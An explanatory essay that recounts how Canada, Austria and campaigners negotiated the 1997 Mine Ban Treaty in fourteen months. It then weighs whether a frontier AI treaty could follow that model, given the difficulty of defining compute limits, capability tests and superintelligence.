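# The Ottawa Process for the Mine Ban Treaty as a Model for an AI Treaty

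## What was the landmine problem, and why had the official forums failed?

The Ottawa Process was a fast-track negotiation that ran from October 1996 to December 1997 and produced the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans its members from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines. Canada and a small group of like-minded governments ran it with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, outside the standing disarmament forums. More than 120 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

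Some people who want binding international rules on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now see the Ottawa Process as a model. They hope that middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight that are not superpowers, could write such rules without waiting for the United States and China. How well the comparison holds depends partly on why Canada left the official forums and whether the same obstacles stand in the way of rules on AI.

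### What the mines did

An anti-personnel mine is a small device, placed on or just under the ground, that explodes when a person steps on it, handles it or comes near it. It works the same way whether that person is a soldier or a child collecting firewood. According to *Anti-personnel mines* (2009), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), war surgeons count mine wounds among the worst they treat. The blast often tears off one or both legs and drives soil, metal, bits of shoe and shattered bone up into the body. Survivors typically need an amputation, several operations and long rehabilitation.

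Mines also stay live after a war ends. The ICRC's *Basic Facts* noted that most victims are civilians who step on a mine after the fighting has stopped. *Landmines* (1993), a joint study by Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion".

Governments and rebels both laid landmines. *Landmines in Mozambique* (Human Rights Watch, 1994) reported that government troops, Renamo rebels and various foreign forces had all laid mines there, sometimes targeting civilians and often scattering the mines at random. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put the number of Soviet mines in Afghanistan at 10 million. The first *Landmine Monitor*, a survey by the ICBL that Human Rights Watch published in 1999, cited a 1993 estimate by American government experts that armies and armed groups had laid more than 65 million mines in the previous fifteen years.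 It also found that 54 countries had made mines and 34 had exported them, but that the worst-hit countries, with few exceptions, had made none. By the mid-1990s, on United Nations and American estimates, soldiers and fighters were planting about 2.5 million mines a year while clearance teams removed 80,000, or roughly one for every thirty laid.

The casualty figures of the time were extrapolated from partial field data. In 1994 the ICRC estimated that anti-personnel mines killed or injured 2,000 people a month, or 24,000 a year. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, gives the pre-ban estimate as 26,000 a year, including casualties from unexploded ordnance. Later researchers, who had better data, identified about 9,000 casualties for 1999, and Landmine Monitor (2019) estimates that the available records missed another 7,000 to 13,000. It puts the yearly total for 1999 to 2006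 at 15,000 to 20,000, counting every kind of mine and explosive remnant. The early figures may therefore have been several thousand too high, but they were of the right order of magnitude. Because mine-laying had already dropped by 1999, the later counts cannot establish the peak toll.

Estimates of the number of mines in the ground proved much less accurate. The common range in the mid-1990s was 80 to 110 million, but by 1998 the US State Department estimated 60 to 70 million, based on its country studies. The estimate for Egypt fell from 23 million to about 2 million after a survey found that officials had apparently listed all kinds of munitions as mines. The total matters less than it seems to, because fear of even a few mines can empty a village. In 1996 the aid group Norwegian People's Aid spent three months clearing a village in Mozambique that all of its roughly 10,000 inhabitants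 had abandoned for fear of mines, and found four.

### Two forums and the rule they shared

Two official bodies could have dealt with landmines. The first was the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva, the standing forum where states negotiate arms-control treaties. The CD and its predecessors produced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members set their own agenda and decide by consensus. It began with 40 member states and now has 65, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. *Towards Ottawa* (Naidoo and McMillin, 1997) gives the membership at the time as 61, including China and Russia. Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world, were not members.

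The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Protocol II dealt with mines, and before the Mine Ban Treaty it was the only international law specific to them. It restricted the use of mines but not their production or stockpiling, and it did not cover civil wars like those that had filled Angola and Cambodia with mines. Any state could join, but by the end of 1995 fewer than 60 had ratified it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted the paradox that Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Somalia had still not joined.

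The CCW's parties also work by consensus. Definitions of consensus vary slightly; *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) quotes the one in the Law of the Sea Convention, "the absence of any formal objection". The CCW had 55 parties in the spring of 1996. If 54 of them had wanted to ban a weapon, 37 votes would have been enough under a two-thirds rule, but under consensus the one remaining state could have blocked the ban alone. The other 54 would have had to accept no agreement or weaken the text until the objector could accept it. Delegates know this from the first day, so they tend to start weakening the text long before anyone objects.

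### The review conference of 1995–96

The parties met to revise Protocol II in Vienna in autumn 1995 and then twice in Geneva, the last time from 22 April to 3 May 1996. Supporters of a ban could not get it onto the agenda, according to Rutherford, and delegates instead negotiated which wars the rules should cover, how long mines could stay live, and what limits to put on transfers. As the last session opened, the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, told delegates that their decisions would determine the fate of 100,000 potential victims over the next five years, the United Nations (1996) reported.

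On 3 May the 55 parties adopted an amended Protocol II. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) sets out its main terms. The protocol now covered civil wars. It outlawed anti-personnel mines that a detector cannot find, and required any mine made after 1 January 1997 to contain at least eight grammes of iron or the equivalent. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with 90 per cent reliability, and carry a back-up that left no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. Hand-laid mines outside marked areas had to meet the same standard. Up to 100 of every 1,000 such mines could therefore fail to blow up on schedule, and one could still be live after four months, with no way for a farmer to tell which by looking.

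A party unable to comply immediately could delay meeting the new standards for its older mines for up to nine years. The protocol came into force on 3 December 1998, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, so the delay could last until the end of 2007. This clause shows the effect of the veto more clearly than any other part of the text. Australia's delegate said that a small number of states had made the long phase-in a condition of agreeing to anything. Even the United States thought nine years was too long, and it regretted that the parties had not agreed on a way to investigate violations, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996).

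Another problem was the word "primarily" in the amended text, which defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed for a person to set off. Critics, including the ICBL, saw a loophole for dual-purpose mines, since a maker could claim that the main target was a tank. Germany and more than 20 other delegations put a narrower reading on record to limit this loophole.

The ICRC's observer called the limits "woefully inadequate". He argued that they banned almost no existing mines and would encourage armies to buy new self-destructing mines that were just as indiscriminate in the short term. Naidoo and McMillin also cite an ICRC study of 26 conflicts, which found few cases in which armies used mines in line with the law or their own doctrine. If soldiers had not followed the old rules, they were unlikely to follow more complicated ones.

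The conference's president, Johan Molander of Sweden, said that the text reflected a consensus between states that did and did not want a ban, and that it would save lives. He had a point. Human Rights Watch reported that by 1999 CCW parties were ceasing to make undetectable mines, apparently including China with its Type 72, one of the two mines that deminers found most often. Russia had destroyed 500,000 mines that did not meet the new requirements. Neither country has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the CCW rule had some effect on two armies that the treaty never bound. Consensus also did not always prevent a ban. The parties outlawed blinding laser weapons at the same review conference, but those existed only as prototypes, so no army had to give anything up.

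Meanwhile, governments were changing their minds quickly. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali counted 14 in favour of a total ban when the Vienna session opened and 34 seven months later. Austria's delegate put the number above 40 on the closing day, as does *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two ICRC officials who later attended the treaty negotiations. The counts may differ partly because France and Portugal both came out for a ban during that last sitting. The pro-ban bloc was growing but had got little of what it wanted, and Ireland's delegate said her government had accepted the text because it was the most that consensus would allow. Canada then announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states later in the year, the October 1996 conference that launched the Ottawa Process.

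### Why some governments preferred the Conference on Disarmament

The CD was still available as an official alternative to the CCW. Several governments wanted to take mines there, and they had a serious case. As Naidoo and McMillin describe it, these governments saw mines as a security question with a humanitarian side. On this view, an army gives up a weapon because its likely opponents give it up too, and a treaty without the main producers does little for anyone's safety. China and Russia were members of the CD, which also had a record of negotiating difficult treaties between rivals. The United States made a similar argument in 1997, saying that a ban without China, Russia and India could not be universal and that it would keep working through the CD.

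Ban supporters focused on the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament (CD), which let a single state stall negotiations. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, a report for aid workers, relayed the suspicion that opponents of a ban were pushing for the CD to undermine the Canadian initiative.

The CD did stall, though not in the way that suspicion implied. In 1997 Mexico, a firm supporter of the ban, led the non-aligned countries in keeping mines off the agenda. It held that nuclear disarmament should come first and feared that a mine ban would take longer in the CD than in the Ottawa Process. The next year an Australian diplomat, John Campbell, sounded out members on negotiating a ban on transfers alone, and could not find a consensus even for that. Twenty-two governments tried again in February 1999. The ICBL opposed them because it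 thought a partial treaty would undercut the norm against having mines at all.

Favouring the CD was not necessarily a sign of bad faith. The 22 governments that did so included Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had already signed the Mine Ban Treaty, as well as the United States, Russia and Turkey, which had not. Whatever their motives, the CD never opened negotiations on mines, and it has not produced a treaty on any subject since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

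### Frontier AI and the same veto

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example). Training one takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers often count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks.

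An AI treaty might cap the compute used to train any one model, forbid attempts at superintelligence, or require outside tests before a company releases a system. The burden of any of these rules would fall mainly on the United States and China, where most of the developers are. In a body that decides by consensus, either country could veto the treaty, and so could any third country that hoped to catch up.

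The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, give some idea of what to expect. In late 2026 its parties agreed only to keep working on possible rules until 2028. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the approach. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, notes that any single country can block an agreement in the talks.

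But those talks concern weapons, and frontier AI is mostly a commercial product that also has military uses. Neither the CD nor the CCW has an obvious mandate over it. Advocates of a frontier AI treaty would have to find or create a forum even if consensus rules were not an obstacle.

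## How was the treaty written and signed in fourteen months?

In May 1996 Canada offered to host a meeting of pro-ban states to discuss strategy. Its government had only recently agreed on a ban. The previous foreign minister, André Ouellet, had wanted to destroy Canada's stockpile of mines, but the defence minister had blocked him. According to *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998), Ouellet then said that in his "personal view" every country should ban mines. Robert Lawson, a foreign ministry official, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, the country's coalition of campaign groups, which flooded the minister's office with messages praising Canada's "new policy". In January 1996 the government announced that it supported a total ban.

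That autumn, officials warned Ouellet's successor, Lloyd Axworthy, that international negotiations were deadlocked. They suggested that Canada form a partnership outside the United Nations with willing governments and campaign groups, build up public pressure and shame the opponents into joining. *A Minister from Manitoba*, Laflamme's review of Axworthy's memoir *My Life in Politics*, reports that Axworthy hesitated. He wrote in the memoir that it would be "cheeky for a middle power like Canada" to go around the UN and launch a treaty on a weapon that most of the world's armies held.

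### The October conference and the deadline

The conference met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Maslen and Herby list 50 states as full participants and 24 as observers. The full participants, which all supported a ban at least in principle, included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, while Russia, India and Pakistan were observers. Delegates expected to agree on two documents: the Ottawa Declaration, which was a political statement, and an Agenda for Action that set out practical steps. The Declaration called for a legally binding ban at the earliest possible time but gave no date. Christopher Kirkey, who studies Canadian foreign policy, said in a talk at the Wilson Center that the United States had been unwilling to accept a formal deadline.

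Axworthy ended his closing speech by inviting every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The delegates had no warning. Jody Williams, the ICBL's coordinator, told Canadian members of parliament a year later that she had seen "the look of shock" on many delegates' faces (House of Commons of Canada, *FAIT Committee Meeting*, 1997). In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999), Williams added that even the states that truly wanted a ban "were horrified". The campaigners gave Axworthy a standing ovation, and the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General backed him at once.

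The surprise was awkward for the governments because they had just endorsed a call for the earliest possible treaty and could not easily object that the following year was too early. If Canada had tried to negotiate the date with them, the Americans would presumably have refused again, and the conference might have ended with only the Declaration.

Canada was taking a risk, because none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council supported the process at the start. Lawson (1997), writing while he was still working on the treaty, recalled that Russia and China rejected the idea of a ban. The United States, Britain and France favoured one in principle but argued that a "coalition of the angels" would have little practical effect. At dinner with Lawson after the October conference, Williams and a few others bet on how many governments would sign. She guessed 36, and the highest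 bet was about 75, according to her speech in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Landmines Convention* (1997), a collection of statements from the signing ceremony.

Canada had decided to go ahead even if few states joined. Williams told the parliamentary committee that Axworthy was prepared to sign with one other country or with ten. The prime minister, Jean Chrétien, said at the signing that his government would have counted even a handful of signatures as an achievement. A large state therefore could not stop the treaty by staying away. The worst likely outcome was a treaty with few members and embarrassment for the foreign minister, who had relied heavily on Canada's diplomatic goodwill to promote it.

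Accounts differ on how carefully Canada had planned this. In 2017 Axworthy insisted that his call had been "a well thought out strategy" (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing*, 2017). But Lawson had written twenty years earlier that the process might have begun as an improvised response, and Axworthy himself admitted in December 1997 that he had been unsure of the results. Most likely, his officials had planned the challenge but could only guess at the response.

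### From Vienna to Ottawa

Austria, not Canada, drafted the treaty. Its delegation brought a draft to the October conference and mentioned it in its remarks but did not formally hand it out, according to a historical note by the United Nations (2010). Austria then discussed the text informally with Canada, Switzerland and a few organisations at the Quakers' UN office in Geneva, and in November its embassies sent it to governments around the world. This was the first of three Austrian drafts, and Maresca (2009), in *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, calls it the basis of the treaty that states adopted.

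On 10 December 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 51/45S, in which it urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement against the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States introduced the resolution, and 115 states eventually sponsored it. The United States could do this without endorsing Canada's plan because the resolution called for talks to finish "as soon as possible" and did not set a date or choose a forum. Maslen and Herby give the result as 157 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. The United Nations (1996) announced 155 votes in favour on the day, and the Implementation Support Unit counts 154. Delegations can tell the UN afterwards how they meant to vote, which may explain the figure of 157.

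Representatives of 111 governments first met to discuss the text in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997. The ICRC argued there for a clear definition, a ban on every activity from production to use, and some independent way of investigating reports of use. It also told governments not to wait for everyone to join. Two major powers had voted against the ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets in 1899, and many states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, yet the vast majority of states had kept to both rules. The meeting did not adopt a text. Austria collected the comments and issued its second draft on 14 March.

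Delegates in Vienna had disagreed about verification, meaning how states would check that others were keeping the treaty. Germany, which was particularly interested in the question, hosted a meeting solely on that subject in Bonn on 24 and 25 April, and 121 countries attended. Germany presented a paper of options, but the two sides remained divided. Austria still sent a revised text to the core group, the small set of governments steering the process, on 28 April. The group asked for more changes on compliance, and the third draft was ready by mid-May.

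Meanwhile, other governments and organisations held regional meetings to recruit supporters. Forty-one African states met at Kempton Park in South Africa in May, and the hosts destroyed more than 5,000 mines as part of the event. Naidoo and McMillin report that the ICRC added six African states to its list of ban supporters as a result. Turkmenistan hosted a Central Asian meeting in June. In July the ICRC hosted about 30 military experts from 18 countries in Manila, and the ICBL gathered 22 states in Australia.

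Governments had to commit themselves at the Brussels conference, held from 24 to 27 June. British and French campaigners had made mines an election issue that spring, and the new governments in both countries now backed the process. Two permanent members of the Security Council had thus changed sides within nine months. Maslen and Herby and the Implementation Support Unit put the attendance at 156 states, while the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, an official history, gives 154. None of them explains the gap, which may come from different ways of counting observers or late arrivals. They all agree on the more important number, the 97 states that signed the Brussels Declaration. Lawson counts 107 supporters by including governments that could not attend.

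The 97 states agreed to use the Austrian text as the basis for negotiations in Oslo and to sign a treaty in Ottawa before the end of the year. The Declaration also required the treaty to include a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiled and cleared mines, and help with clearance in affected countries. It did not mention help for mine victims or a duty to clear mines already in the ground.

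The formal negotiation opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, the day after Diana, Princess of Wales, died in Paris. She had visited mine victims in Angola and Bosnia that year, and her death drew huge press attention to the talks. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and at least 90 of them took part in full, according to Naidoo and McMillin. The South African ambassador Jakob Selebi chaired and could call a vote if consensus failed. Delegates refused the exemptions that the United States asked for. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) compares the mood to a big family reunion, but Human Rights Watch (2011) later admitted that campaigners privately feared that many small amendments would ruin the text. The conference was scheduled to last three weeks, but delegates finished early, agreeing on the text on 17 September and formally adopting it the next day.

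Canada spent the remaining eleven weeks seeking signatories. In October the Nobel committee awarded the Peace Prize to the ICBL and Williams, and soon after, at a Commonwealth summit, six more countries promised to sign. In November, Naidoo and McMillin predicted 70 to 100 signatures. Just before the ceremony, the Ottawa Citizen reported that Canadian officials expected at least 110 and that Williams was still predicting up to 121.

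The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, a little under fourteen months after Axworthy's speech, and more than 120 states signed within days. About 2,400 people attended the surrounding events. Sources give the number of signatories as 121 (Maslen and Herby, and Williams), 122 (the Implementation Support Unit) or 123 (Disarmament Diplomacy). Disarmament Diplomacy lists all 123 names under 4 December, the last day in Ottawa. Signing moved to UN headquarters in New York on 5 December, and the total had reached 124 by the end of April 1998, so the higher counts may include a state or two that signed in New York just after the ceremony.

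### What made it fast

Lawson thought the deadline mattered most. Canadian officials believed the key was to keep to Axworthy's date and hold a series of meetings where campaigners and the press could put pressure on governments. The date alone would have done little, but in Brussels governments publicly promised to meet it. After that, a minister who wanted more time had to break a signed commitment.

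Austria's control of the draft also saved time. Delegates in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels commented on the text but did not have to agree on its wording, so a dispute could not block the next version. Austria also used much language that states had already negotiated elsewhere, some of it only months before. The definition of "transfer" came almost word for word from the CCW's amended mine protocol, which had taken it from a UN register of arms sales. Other parts drew on the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention.

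Canada, Austria, Germany, Belgium, Norway and then Canada again hosted the meetings in turn. Each host had its own reason to make its stage succeed. Hosting also let Germany press its case on verification without delaying the rest of the text. In the meetings before the formal negotiation, governments could hear each other's objections and Austria could respond to them months before anyone had to vote. By the time Selebi opened the Oslo conference, most delegates had been discussing the text since February.

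The core group met informally and had no fixed membership, which is probably why sources disagree about who was in it. Lawson lists 11 states: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. The official history lists ten in one place, leaving out Germany, and in another adds three countries with mines in the ground: Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Nicaragua. A group of that size could work quickly. It received the revised text three days after the Bonn meeting, and Austria issued a new draft about two weeks later.

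These explanations come mostly from participants, who had some reason to credit their own method. Other conditions also helped. More than 40 states already supported a ban before the October conference, and campaigners had been working for one since 1991. Velin traces the friendly mood in Oslo to relationships that had grown over the previous two years, while many governments were changing their policies on mines. The elections in Britain and France came at a convenient time, and Diana's death brought attention that nobody had planned. The political work behind the fourteen-month negotiation took about six years.

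### How three clauses changed

The definition of an anti-personnel mine caused some of the sharpest arguments. Austria's first draft copied the CCW wording, including the word "primarily", which critics saw as a loophole for dual-purpose mines. In Vienna, opinion split about evenly on whether to keep the word. The ICRC and the ICBL both pressed for its removal, and a growing number of states agreed with them over the following months.

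Austria deleted the word "primarily" from its March draft but offered the word's defenders a concession. Many armies fit anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person triggers such a device, the new definition might have covered these mines without "primarily". The draft therefore stated that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it carries such a device. Austria took the idea from the narrower reading that Germany and others had put on record when they accepted the CCW text.

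Sweden and the United Kingdom still had doubts in Brussels because the new definition no longer matched the CCW's. In Oslo, Australia proposed exempting mines that could harm only combatants, but the proposal failed, partly because delegates did not believe such mines existed. Britain succeeded in having an anti-handling device defined as one that reacts when someone tampers with a mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. Several states took this to mean that a mine that explodes at an accidental touch is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. The ICRC supported that reading but said it would need to monitor how states applied it. The final text bans any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity, or contact of a person" and able to injure, disable or kill. It also covers improvised devices that work the same way.

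The deadline for destroying stockpiles grew longer with each draft. The first draft allowed one year, extendable by another. Several governments called this unrealistic, so the March draft allowed three years with no extension. In Oslo the negotiators settled on four. A state may also keep some mines for training deminers. Italy wanted a numerical limit on these, but the final text allows only the "minimum number absolutely necessary". Several delegations stated for the record that they understood this to mean one or two thousand. Germany spoke of "thousands, not tens of thousands".

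Clearing mines from the ground was harder, because the countries with the most mines often had the least money. The first draft gave states five years to do it, with a possible two more. Delegates in Vienna pointed out that the worst-affected states might need decades and would hesitate to join a treaty they were sure to break. Some suggested that states should fence and mark their minefields, with no deadline for clearing them. Austria's March draft gave states ten years to clear defined minefields but set no deadline for mines scattered elsewhere.

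That compromise pleased few people. Some states thought even ten years was unrealistic. Britain, thinking of the Falkland Islands, where plastic mines were very hard to find, wanted an exception for land with little economic value and minimal risk to civilians. The ICRC worried that a promise to clear mines "as soon as possible" would remove any urgency. It proposed keeping the ten years and letting states apply for more time, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already did. Negotiators in Oslo adopted the idea and dropped the distinction between minefields and other mined land. Every member must clear all known mined areas within ten years of joining, but a badly affected state can ask the other members for extensions of up to ten years at a time.

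In all three cases, the negotiators accommodated states' difficulties without creating a general right to keep using mines. They gave states more time to destroy and clear their mines, and made clear that anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices fell outside the ban. But they rejected one state's proposal to allow mine use "under exceptional circumstances" and dropped the idea of a transition period during which members could put off their obligations. The CCW's long phase-in, by contrast, had let armies keep using older mines.

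### What the treaty requires

A member of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years, except for a few kept for training, and clear its mined land within ten. It must mark, monitor and fence dangerous areas until they are cleared. It must also report its progress to the UN and pass any national laws needed to punish violations. Members can ask for fact-finding missions when they doubt another state's compliance. A state cannot join with reservations, which are formal exceptions to particular articles, but it can later withdraw.

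States that can afford it must help others clear mines, destroy stockpiles, and care for mine victims. None of the three Austrian drafts had included help for survivors. The ICRC and the ICBL pushed for it, and the ICBL secured wording on survivors' return to social and working life as well as their medical care. A proposal to put victim assistance among the core obligations in the first article failed. According to the official history, the treaty was still the first multilateral arms control agreement to address the needs of a weapon's victims.

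Signing alone did not make the treaty binding. Austria's first draft had proposed that it take effect six months after 40 states ratified it, usually through a vote in parliament. Some governments thought 40 was too many. The ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two ratifications, and that a ban observed by even a few states would save lives. Other governments wanted a higher number because they did not want to give up a weapon while most of their neighbours kept it. The negotiators kept the threshold at 40. They did not require ratification by any particular state, so Niue, a Pacific island with a few thousand inhabitants, counted as much towards the 40 as a former mine producer. At Belgium's suggestion, they also let states that ratified early apply the core bans provisionally before the treaty took effect.

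Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at the signing ceremony, and 11 states had ratified by the end of April 1998. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch had told Canada's parliament that campaigners hoped the treaty would take effect within one year, or two at most. The fortieth ratification came in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, fifteen months after the signing.

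## Could a frontier AI treaty be written that fast?

The Mine Ban Treaty was written quickly partly because of the procedure its supporters used, which any government could copy, and partly because an anti-personnel mine is much easier to define than a dangerous AI system.

### What a government could copy

Nothing about the deadline was specific to mines. A foreign minister who wanted an AI treaty could announce a signing date, ask one trusted government to write the draft, and have several others take turns hosting the meetings. The deadline would put the most pressure on governments that already wanted a treaty, as more than 40 governments did when Canada set its date.

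Negotiators would also have existing drafts to work from. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a 14-article treaty that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. It has 15 articles, with a commentary and historical precedents for most of them.

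Members of the MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Smaller runs would need advance approval only if they exceeded 10²² FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and suggests a milder one. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

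These drafts are less finished than they look. MIRI's web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and that its numbers are guesses. It has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, so negotiators would still have to settle how many states must ratify, a question that caused an argument in 1997. Government lawyers could fill that gap in weeks, but they would find it harder to agree on what the treaty covers.

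### One sentence for mines, twenty definitions for AI

An army engineer can usually tell whether a device fits the Mine Ban Treaty's one-sentence definition. The definition sets no numerical limit, so a manufacturer cannot escape it with a smaller or more sophisticated mine, and it does not go out of date. The treaty also banned all such mines, so delegates never had to agree on how powerful a permitted mine could be. Delegates still argued for months over the word "primarily".

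Scher and colleagues need 20 definitions and leave some details, including exactly what counts as an AI chip, to annexes that nobody has written. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. The rest of this comparison depends on whether a treaty would prohibit large training runs, dangerous capabilities or superintelligence itself.

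### Limits on training compute

Most proposals limit how much compute a developer can use to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Governments have already used compute thresholds in regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

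The proposals differ greatly on how much training compute should trigger regulation or a ban. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds for some form of regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Negotiators could not settle this by asking scientists because, as Scher and colleagues say, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

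They would also have to agree on how to count computing operations. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers can also train models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. A company could argue that, under his wording, such a run used no FLOP. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. The dispute resembles the one over "primarily", except that developers keep changing their number formats.

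A developer can also build a powerful model while staying under a compute limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the existing thresholds covers inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A model might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to do a task in one attempt, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training, or less than 10²³ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁵. Under MIRI's rules, the developer would probably need approval for the work, but it would not be banned.

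Thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a conference opens with a proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and follows the Ottawa timetable. At the slowest rate, the same capability would need about 3.6 times less compute by the signing and 14 times less by entry into force, so the limit would have to fall to about 7 × 10²² FLOP to still cover it. At the fastest rate, the limit would have to fall about 20,000-fold by entry into force, far below the level at which MIRI would ask for any oversight.

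A limit on compute might slow that decline. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so restricting it could hold back the improvements that make thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues do not rely on this effect and would also ban much of the research. That would make their treaty much harder to negotiate, because delegates would have to agree on which research to forbid.

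Finally, compute limits restrict some harmless work. A large run might produce a medical tool or software for self-driving cars, so MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body grant exceptions. Models that people already use are a bigger problem. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. Miotti's 2023 text prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above that level. If it had taken effect unchanged, everyone with a copy of those models would have been violating it. MIRI's draft leaves existing models alone and limits further training of them.

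### Limits on what a model can do

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability limit would therefore take effect only after a dangerous model existed. By then someone could have copied or stolen it.

Tests of finished models are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the instructions can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not regard its tests as a certificate of safety. A developer that wanted a low score could test its model badly. Even a model that passes a fair test may become more dangerous a year later if users find a better way to prompt it.

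Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who writes about AI testing and argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions perfectly and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. He suggests tests that would be hard to dispute, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial might persuade a government to act, but it would be a slow and expensive way to enforce a treaty.

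A treaty could avoid the problem by making developers prove that their systems are safe, so that uncertainty counts against them. But diplomats would then have to agree on what counts as proof, and the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the testing organisation METR.

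### A ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence is closest in form to the mine ban, because a drafter can write it in one sentence. Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains", while Scher and colleagues define it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

An inspector would struggle to apply either definition. The word "most" invites arguments over which domains count. Miotti would also ban AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a lawyer could argue that ordinary commercial models already qualify. MIRI's definition would not cover today's useful products, but nobody could safely test whether a system met it.

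States have banned weapons early in the past, and Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. But that protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people, whereas a company might create superintelligence without intending to. It could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was only building a better programming assistant.

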